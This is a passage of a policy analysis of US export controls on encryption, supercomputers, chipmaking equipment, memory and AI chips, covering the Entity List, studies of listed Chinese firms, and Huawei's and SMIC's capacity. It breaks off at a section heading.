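A National Research Council committee accepted in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. It also found that they had weakened products sold in the United States, because many firms preferred to make one version for all customers. Because most people never change the software they are given, the controls probably worked against careless users for a few years, while doing little to stop the criminals and foreign governments that worried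 officials most.

The controls helped some foreign firms, such as the German company Brokat, which sold strong encryption to banks that could not get it from American suppliers. But no foreign browser displaced Netscape's or Microsoft's, and Brokat filed for insolvency in 2001, after the rules had eased and the dot-com boom had ended. As with satellites, the controls gave competitors an opportunity, but American firms did not lose the market.

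In January 2000 the Commerce Department began to allow exports of mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries, after a technical review. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys designed for 1990s exports, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

### Supercomputers

Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. It ran on tens of thousands of Intel processors, and NUDT planned to roughly double its peak speed with newer ones. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply the parts, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 BIS added NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centres to the Entity List, saying it believed their machines were used in work on nuclear explosives.

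Sixteen months later, a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, took first place in the world ranking. It ran almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test and used 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors. Many people took this as proof that the refusal had backfired.

The dates don't fit that explanation very well. Designing a processor and building a supercomputer around it takes years, so the SW26010 must have been well under way before the refusal. A machine in Jinan had already used about 8,700 processors from the same Chinese family in 2011. The Wuxi centre was not on the Entity List in 2016, and BIS did not add it until 2021. The refusal did not cause the chip, but it may have persuaded officials in Beijing to spend more on the project or finish it sooner, since any Chinese centre could now fear being next.

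The refusal more plausibly led to NUDT's own replacement part, the Matrix-2000, an accelerator it designed and used to upgrade Tianhe-2 in place of the Intel accelerators it had wanted. Even this project probably built on earlier work, because NUDT was already describing a Chinese accelerator in public in July 2015. NUDT could also still get American chip-design software because Cadence sold it illegally. The upgrade came about two years late and made the machine a little less than twice as fast. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the listed buyer, while China as a whole gained a faster machine from a project that the refusal did not affect.

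TaihuLight was also less capable than its ranking suggests. Its memory was slow for a machine of its size, and it finished behind Tianhe-2 on a test closer to many scientific programs. The United States took back first place in 2018. Intel lost an important order but kept most of its Chinese market, and most of the 167 Chinese machines in the June 2016 ranking used Intel processors.

### Foreign availability and the cost of copying

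Officials usually judge foreign availability by whether another supplier sells an equivalent product today. That test was nearly sufficient for encryption, because once one person had written a strong program, anyone could copy it at almost no cost. Blocking sales could therefore affect only which encryption people used by default. Ease of copying is also a problem for controls on access to AI models.

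Satellites show why officials also need to consider a product's components. Europe could sell a finished satellite to China, but it had trouble replacing every American component. A control on a few parts that only American firms made could have given Washington much of the same power over Chinese launches, without making a Canadian customer wait months for a technical discussion. But it would also have left European firms with fewer parts to replace, which might have made it easier to design satellites without them. How long such a control remains effective depends on how hard those parts are to copy.

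China had no obvious foreign replacement for the supercomputer chips it was refused, since the main alternatives were also American. The replacement came from Chinese institutes that had been developing processors for years with government money. Copying Intel's whole business would have been enormously expensive, but a supercomputing centre needed only tens of thousands of chips, could pay almost any price and could rewrite its own software. The institutes' chip, the SW26010, was good enough for supercomputing centres but of little use to banks or internet companies, which needed chips that ran ordinary programs.

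A test of foreign availability that looks only at existing products will miss this kind of replacement, because nobody sells it yet. Officials would also need to know what the target is developing and how much worse a substitute it would accept. This is harder to find out than what competitors sell, but it determines how long a refusal can delay the target.

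## What a listing does to the listed firm

The Entity List has grown a great deal since BIS used it against China's supercomputing centres in 2015. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year. Since then it has added about 140 a year on average, and 308 in 2024, as Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) report in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. Some listed firms lost most of their business while others kept growing, partly because the terms of their listings differed.

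### Getting on and off the list

Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, vote on which firms to list. A majority can add a firm, but removing one or changing the terms of its listing takes a unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the President.

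The committee can list a firm without proving that it broke any law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the firm has acted against US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can also list a firm because the firm's government kept American officials from checking how the firm used its purchases.

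A listed firm can ask the committee to remove it, but cannot appeal a refusal within BIS. Removals are rare and often correct clerical errors, according to Albertson and colleagues. BIS did remove several Chinese entries in November 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

A vote to list a firm has no effect on exporters until the Commerce Department publishes the listing or writes to them individually. The committee must normally vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal, but there is no deadline for publication. By June 2026, listings were pending for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)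 had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A firm's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that Washington considers it harmless.

Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. Most listed Chinese firms face a presumption of denial for all items subject to US export rules. The chipmaker SMIC got much easier terms. BIS applied the presumption only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and it reviewed everything else case by case, according to International Trade Insights (2020). The word "uniquely" made the presumption very narrow, because much of the equipment for advanced chips can also make older ones.

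### A study of 149 listed firms

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 in Orbis, a commercial database of public and private firms. Of the 1,227 Chinese firms they counted on the Entity List, they found 660 in Orbis, and 149 of those had enough data to study.

BIS listed these firms in different years, so the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. They compared the firms listed in a given year with firms that were not on the list, or not yet on it, and measured changes from the year before the listing. They gave more weight to the comparison firms that most resembled the listed ones. Each comparison firm's weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that a firm with its characteristics belongs to the listed group. A *p* of 0.5 gives a weight of 1, and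 a *p* of 0.1 gives about 0.11. The researchers then averaged the effects across the groups listed in different years.

| Measure | Average effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Current liabilities | −42% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | No significant change |
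| Solvency ratio and current ratio (measures of ability to pay debts) | No significant change |

These percentages may be too large. The study estimates effects on the logarithm of each measure and does not describe converting the results into percentages. If the 58 percent figure is unconverted, revenue fell by about 44 percent, which is still a heavy loss.

The losses also grew over time. Reported revenue was down 35 percent one year after listing and 82 percent after five years, while employment was down 17 percent and then 64 percent. But only firms listed before 2020 had five years of accounts after listing, so some of the apparent growth in losses may come from comparing different firms.

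A listing restricts only what a firm can buy, but the listed firms' sales also fell sharply. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firms' products got worse without American parts, that customers avoided a supplier they now considered risky, or that the firms could not make enough to fill their orders. The data can't separate these explanations. The firms seem to have used up cash while keeping their workers and machinery, as a company might if it expected the trouble to pass.

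The researchers compared industries by repeatedly pairing each listed firm with a randomly chosen unlisted one in the same industry, favouring firms with similar revenue, assets and profit. Revenue fell in every industry group, fastest in electronics and computing. Computer firms cut staff within a year, and costs rose at electronics firms, but neither group's assets changed significantly. The researchers think state support may have protected some of these firms, although the groups were small, so a real change could have gone undetected.

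### Which firms the study leaves out

BIS targets firms with military ties or important technology. If those firms would otherwise have outgrown the comparison firms, the study's estimate of their losses is too low. The two groups followed similar trends before the listings, which makes this bias less likely.

The researchers also needed at least three years of accounts after each listing. This excluded firms that closed or stopped reporting, so the survivors' steady solvency is weak evidence of how many firms failed. It also excluded the 491 Chinese firms that BIS listed in 2023 and 2024, when chip controls were tightening most.

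The listed firms in the sample were fairly small. Before their listings, they averaged 637 employees and annual revenue of about 700 million yuan, or roughly $100 million. The figures vary too little around these averages for the sample to include Huawei or SMIC.

Other omissions could make the losses look larger than they were. If a listed firm's owner moves its contracts to a new company, the old firm's accounts show a collapse even though the business continues. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically observe such companies. Customers might also move to an unlisted competitor that serves as a comparison firm. The method would then count the same orders twice, once as the listed firm's loss and once as growth it should have had.

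Firms' intangible assets partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years, possibly because the firms patented more. The study states that its results do not show whether listings stopped the spread of technology or reduced firms' ability to innovate. It also does not measure subsidies, so it can't show whether a firm stayed solvent through its own efforts.

### ZTE, Jinhua, Huawei and SMIC

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, nearly shut down in 2018 because of a denial order, a harsher penalty than being put on the Entity List. BIS had listed the company in March 2016 for a scheme to send American goods to Iran. Temporary licences kept its supplies coming until BIS removed it from the list a year later, after it agreed to plead guilty. ZTE then lied about disciplining the employees involved. In April 2018 BIS responded with the denial order, which cut the company off from all goods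 under US export rules. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Trump intervened, and ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept American-chosen compliance monitors. BIS lifted the order in July. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018, not much more than the fine, and made a profit the following year.

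**Fujian Jinhua**, a state-backed maker of memory chips, got no such reprieve. When BIS listed it in October 2018, its $6 billion plant was within months of full production, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. The Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) called the planned output, which probably used American technology, a threat to the long-term viability of American suppliers. BIS imposed a presumption of denial on all items and allowed no exceptions. American and European suppliers and engineers left, and Jinhua reportedly stopped production in early 2019.

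In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. The acquittal did not require BIS to remove the company from the list, because a listing needs much less evidence than a conviction. By then the plant may have had another use. In August 2023 the leading association of chip companies warned that Huawei was building a secret network of chip factories that included Jinhua.

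Huawei's revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019, the year BIS listed it. It had stockpiled parts, and temporary licences let it maintain existing networks. American companies could still legally sell it some chips they made abroad. The listing hurt its phone sales outside China, because new models lost access to Google's apps, but sales at home made up for this.

Much more damage followed in 2020, when BIS used the foreign direct product rule to stop Taiwanese factories from making chips for Huawei. The company's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and revenue from phones and other consumer products fell by half. Part of this decline came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, although Huawei sold Honor because of the restrictions.

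In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, 3 percent below the 2020 peak but still far below its earlier growth path. Had revenue grown by 10 percent a year after 2020, about half its earlier pace, it would have reached 1.3 trillion yuan in 2024.

**SMIC** lost the least. It could still seek supplies for its older production lines with a reasonable chance of approval, and a worldwide chip shortage filled its order book. Its revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020, the year BIS listed it, to $7.3 billion in 2022. Within three years of the listing, SMIC was making the main processor for Huawei's new phone, although the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) had expected the listing to hurt Huawei further by weakening one of its suppliers.

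### Why the outcomes differed

ZTE and Huawei are the best evidence that the breadth of a restriction matters, because each faced both a weaker and a stronger one. ZTE kept operating while on the Entity List with temporary licences, then stopped within weeks under the denial order. Huawei grew while Taiwanese factories could supply it and shrank after they had to stop. Firm size and government backing can't easily explain these shifts, since neither changed much in so short a time.

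Jinhua and SMIC differed in how much they had already built. Jinhua still needed foreign machines and engineers to finish its only plant, and it had no established business to pay for the delay. SMIC had working factories, experienced staff and paying customers. A complete cut-off would have hurt SMIC too, but SMIC would have kept equipment and skills that Jinhua never had the chance to acquire.

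Huawei also had the resources to wait. It spent 143 billion yuan on research in 2021, more than a fifth of its revenue, and it still sold network equipment and other products. Few of the firms in the MITRE study probably had comparable resources, so their losses are a better guide to what happens to an ordinary listed firm than Huawei's recovery, which shows what a very large firm can do with several years and strong support at home.

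ZTE's quick recovery is weaker evidence of resilience, because after three months BIS lifted the order that had cut off its supplies. The company might not have survived a year without them. That risk gave Washington enough leverage to make ZTE replace its board, but lifting the order also gave ZTE time to prepare for another one.

### Unlisted subsidiaries

A listing covers only what BIS names, so a listed firm's unlisted subsidiaries can keep buying if they are separate companies and do not pass the goods to their parent. Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks, cites Haucore, a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur Group. Haucore bought advanced components from Western companies and sold finished products to China's defence sector before BIS listed it.

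The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. The rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds listed owners' stakes together, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If one listed firm owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, the rule covers the company because their combined stake is 55 percent. If the second firm cuts its stake to 15 percent, the total falls to 45 percent and the rule no longer automatically covers the company.

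This would have saved BIS from finding and naming every subsidiary. It also gave exporters much more work, because they had to investigate a buyer's owners as well as check its name. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), the rule imposed strict liability, so an exporter could break it without knowing who owned the buyer. The rule would not have covered Honor after the sale, since Huawei kept no stake in the company.

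The rule restricting affiliates was in force for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, which paused some of its own measures against American companies. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, after which the restrictions will return unless it acts again. Beijing announced matching two-month extensions, including one for its pause on export controls against 16 American entities (Ma 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

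The November 2026 US restrictions on AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies depend on where a customer has its headquarters, whether or not it is on the Entity List. Sellers must also check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid these restrictions just by renting the chips through a new subsidiary abroad, as long as the seller can find out who owns the subsidiary.

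## Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory

The Entity List restricts named buyers, but some US controls apply to every buyer in China. The most important of these cover the machines that make advanced chips and the memory that AI chips need. Only a few companies make either, and several are not American.

### Why advanced chips depend on a few machines

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto the film, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below or deposit new material. An advanced chip has dozens of layers.

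Lithography limits how small the parts of a chip can be, because light blurs any pattern much finer than its own wavelength. The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly:

*line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k depends on how well the factory has tuned its process, and it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, they print lines about 39 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k of 0.32, they print lines about 13 nanometres wide.

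Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for a sale to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

Names such as "7-nanometre" refer to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip. A factory without EUV can still make chips of this class by printing a layer in several passes, with each pass adding lines in the gaps between earlier ones. One pass on an immersion machine can place wires as close as about 77 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and a second pass halves that to about 38.5. SMIC's newest process, N+3, has wires as little as 32.5 nanometres apart, according to Tom's Hardware, so its finest layers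 need more than two passes.

Extra passes take up machine time, so the same factory makes fewer wafers. They also create more chances for a pattern to shift or a particle to land on the wafer, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, then:

*yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)*

Defects therefore reduce yield most for large chips. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor with an assumed yield of 70 percent. The table applies the same defect density to the larger dies (pieces of silicon) in AI chips.

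| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 AI chip (each of two dies) | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, its 2025 AI chip (each of two dies) | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

Epoch AI thinks that yield is the likely reason why Huawei made its dies smaller in 2026, as it came to rely more on SMIC and less on dies from Taiwan's TSMC. (Real yields of AI chips can be better than this, because a maker can switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.)

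### How good SMIC's chips are

The best evidence comes from companies that buy Chinese phones and take the chips apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the N+3 process in the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared that processor with one made on TSMC's N6 process and found a similar density of transistors, the switches that do the computing. TSMC started making N6 chips in volume in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind in density. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

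Examining a chip bought in a shop can't reveal how many others failed in the factory. SemiAnalysis judged that N+3 did not match N6 in cost or maturity, and a TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges". The often-repeated figures are much less certain. An Asia Society article puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and its yield at about a third of TSMC's, but it gives no source for these estimates, and it argues for keeping the controls.

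SMIC's accounts show strong demand. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). In the previous quarter, it used 93.7 percent of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). These figures cover all its chips, most of which are older types. For advanced chips, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of manufacturing capacity that limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than any lack of design skill.

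Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to be no more advanced than the 5-nanometre class until at least 2030, because it doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV prototype with parts from older ASML machines. A prototype could help China get there sooner, but it is still far from a machine that can print thousands of wafers a month.

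### Why memory became the tighter limit

An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and connecting the stack to the processor through thousands of short wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States lead the market.

BIS did not control HBM as a separate product until December 2024, more than two years after it restricted advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese firms used the delay to buy HBM, including about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Huawei had also obtained processor dies from TSMC through another company, in breach of the controls. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the number of dies at close to three million.

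By 2025 Huawei therefore had more dies than it had memory for. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips. Epoch AI later put the year's output at 800,000 chips, after counting the stockpile and smuggled memory. In both estimates, Huawei's output depended on how much memory it could find.

CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, is expanding HBM production quickly from a very low base. SemiAnalysis estimates that it started about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will start 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its HBM is about two generations behind the best. According to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), CXMT announced in September 2026 that its fifth-generation memory technology was in mass production, but the products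 it showed were the kind used in phones.

Huawei has adapted its chips to the shortage. One version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, appears to use memory similar to that in phones, which CXMT can make in large quantities. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a user, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once. Generating the answer word by word needs much faster memory, so Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for a second version, the 950DT.

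### Huawei's output in 2026 and after

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. To compare the chips, it divides each one's peak computing speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and its 910C as about 0.8.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
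| 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100 equivalents, so Huawei's share is 3.8 percent. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share would be 6 percent. More than 40 percent of Huawei's total depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026.

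The estimate assumes that Huawei gets 80 percent of the stockpiled and smuggled memory and 75 percent of CXMT's HBM, and that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM. Epoch AI calls its figure for smuggling highly speculative, since it comes from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Peak speed also doesn't account for software, where Huawei is weaker, or memory speed, where it is closer to Nvidia. The estimate leaves out other Chinese companies that make AI chips, so it doesn't measure China's total computing power. But the gap is wide enough that even if Huawei made twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, its share would still be under 8 percent.

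McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden and wants to keep the controls, reached a similar result in December 2025. He estimated that Huawei's computing power in 2026 would be under 3 percent of Nvidia's, or 4 percent if Huawei made twice as many chips.

For later years, Epoch AI asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
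|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The last row is roughly the product of the other two. CXMT's growth removes much of the memory shortage by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips have improved much more than Huawei's, which depend on SMIC's process. Lithography then becomes the main limit again. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

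Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit by stacking two layers of processor. It plans to do this in an AI chip in 2030, and by 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Stacking two layers at most doubles the density, and it worsens the yield problem because both dies have to work. Nvidia also plans to stack its processors, in 2028. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready three quarters early. That may narrow the performance gap, but it won't give Huawei any more memory.

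### What leaks when one country acts alone

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but they have competitors in Europe and Japan. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, measures how trade changed after four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023. It uses monthly exports of 32 types of chips, equipment and wafers from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

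The method adds a second comparison to difference-in-differences. It compares the change in exports of controlled products to China with the changes in exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled chip products to China. This removes the effects of a worldwide boom in one product or a general change in trade with China.

| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
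|---|---|
| Chips from the US | −22% to −36% |
| Equipment from the US | No significant change |
| Equipment from the six other economies | +66% |
| of which: EU | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The 66 percent increase was worth about $11.5 billion a year. It shrank to about 37 percent when Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products. An increase of 37 percent is still large, but the drop suggests that part of the original figure came from China's factory-building boom.

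Trade statistics put old and new models under the same code, so these numbers don't show whether China got the machines Washington most wanted to deny it. Chinese firms unable to buy the most advanced machines reportedly bought more of the older ones that were still allowed. They also bought early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" all the equipment they had bought, which suggests that some of it was unused.

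Some of the equipment China bought from other countries came from American companies. Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, and US toolmakers had been moving production abroad. According to CSIS, the three largest sold China about 1.1 times as much equipment as the United States exported there in 2016, and 3.1 times as much in 2024. One of them, KLA, had factories in Israel and Singapore as well as California, and its head told investors in 2020 that a new US rule would affect the tools made in California. So part of Singapore's 94 percent increase probably came from American companies' sales. In such cases the United States lost the manufacturing work and China still got the machines. The foreign direct product rule can close this gap, but only if BIS applies it strictly.

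The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023, but sales didn't fall at first. Bonnet and colleagues link the US rules that took effect in November 2023 to a 74 percent rise in equipment exports from other economies, compared with a 28 percent rise for the October 2022 rules. They think Chinese firms were rushing to buy before the allies tightened their controls further. Their data end in August 2024, too early to show whether purchases dropped after the rush.

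The allies' help made the most difference with EUV. One company makes the machines and one government licenses them, so the Dutch decision was enough to stop sales. The Dutch controls on immersion DUV covered only the more advanced models. China could keep buying the others, which can do some of the same work with enough passes.

### Do equipment controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Two studies from the same think tank disagree. In one, Allen argues that China's drive to replace foreign machines began before the export controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets that included a Chinese immersion machine before 2025 and a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States never restricted that equipment. Allen argues that the difficulty of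 a technology predicts China's progress better than whether it is controlled.

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the Chinese government's plans to replace foreign chipmaking machines had long failed because Chinese factories preferred them. The controls changed that preference, because a factory that fears being cut off has a reason to buy a worse local machine and help its maker improve it. They report that Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Their share reached 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition.

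The sources of these shares probably count differently, so the exact pace is uncertain. Allen's data give 9.6 percent for 2023, while Bernstein estimated 15 percent. The 2025 figure doesn't show that China beat its 30 percent target, although Shivakumar and his co-authors say it did. The roadmap, as Allen quotes it, set that target for equipment that makes 14- to 20-nanometre chips, while the recent gains were probably mostly in machines for older chips.

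Allen accepts part of the other side's argument. After Washington cut off ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people, some from its suppliers, to work on removing American technology from its production, even though no significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time. If the fear of controls was enough to start such efforts, relaxing the controls now would probably not end them.

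Chinese toolmakers have gained most where they were already fairly close to their foreign competitors, and the controls probably helped them there by bringing in customers. They have gained least in advanced lithography, the area that also holds back SMIC, because extra demand helps little without a working machine. If Epoch AI is right that China won't have its own advanced machines before 2030, China will have been denied EUV for more than a decade and will have missed a target it set before the denial began. This makes EUV the strongest case in the report so far of a narrow control that denied a capability, though China's targets were often too optimistic and it might have missed this one anyway. The evidence for controls on ordinary chipmaking tools is much weaker, since China could buy many of them elsewhere and is now learning to make them.

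### The bill on older lithography machines

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on DUV machines, and Congress is considering whether to block further sales of them. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would originally have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China, even for making older chips (Congressman Baumgartner's office, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would have extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

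The bill would also restrict support for machines that China already has, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). That could matter more than the ban on sales, because a factory can stockpile machines before a sales ban but will still need spare parts and repairs for them.

The Dutch government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. The EU's trade commissioner has also objected to allies imposing controls on one another, and China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

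On 8 December 2026 House leaders released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a softened MATCH Act and measures on AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill that week. McGuire told them that the new version of the act would still ban the use of US technology in several critical tools that China can currently buy. The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the act.

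## Limits on AI chip sales and China's computing power

Controls on equipment and memory limit how many AI chips China can make. The United States also limits which finished chips Chinese firms can buy. It has changed those limits several times since 2022, and Beijing has added its own since 2025.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS decides which AI chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

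*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length*

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. BIS can therefore use the formula to compare chips whose makers quote speeds for different bit lengths.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. The newer H100 was far over both.

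The second test, for connection speed, made sense because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips waiting for each other's results. But the controls covered only chips that met both tests. Nvidia therefore cut the connection speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second, left their calculating speed unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

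BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test, so that any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Because it worried that makers would split one powerful chip into several weaker ones, it also added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The rule now also covered chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density was at least 3.2, and chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density was at least 1.6.

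Nvidia then designed the H20, which was just below both limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
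| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the gap, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every AI chip available to Chinese firms. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 155,000 H100s, a third of all the AI computing power China had legally imported by the time of the count. A stricter rule in 2022 wouldn't have kept out all of this computing power, since some buyers would have settled for weaker chips or turned to smugglers.

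### The H20, stopped and allowed again

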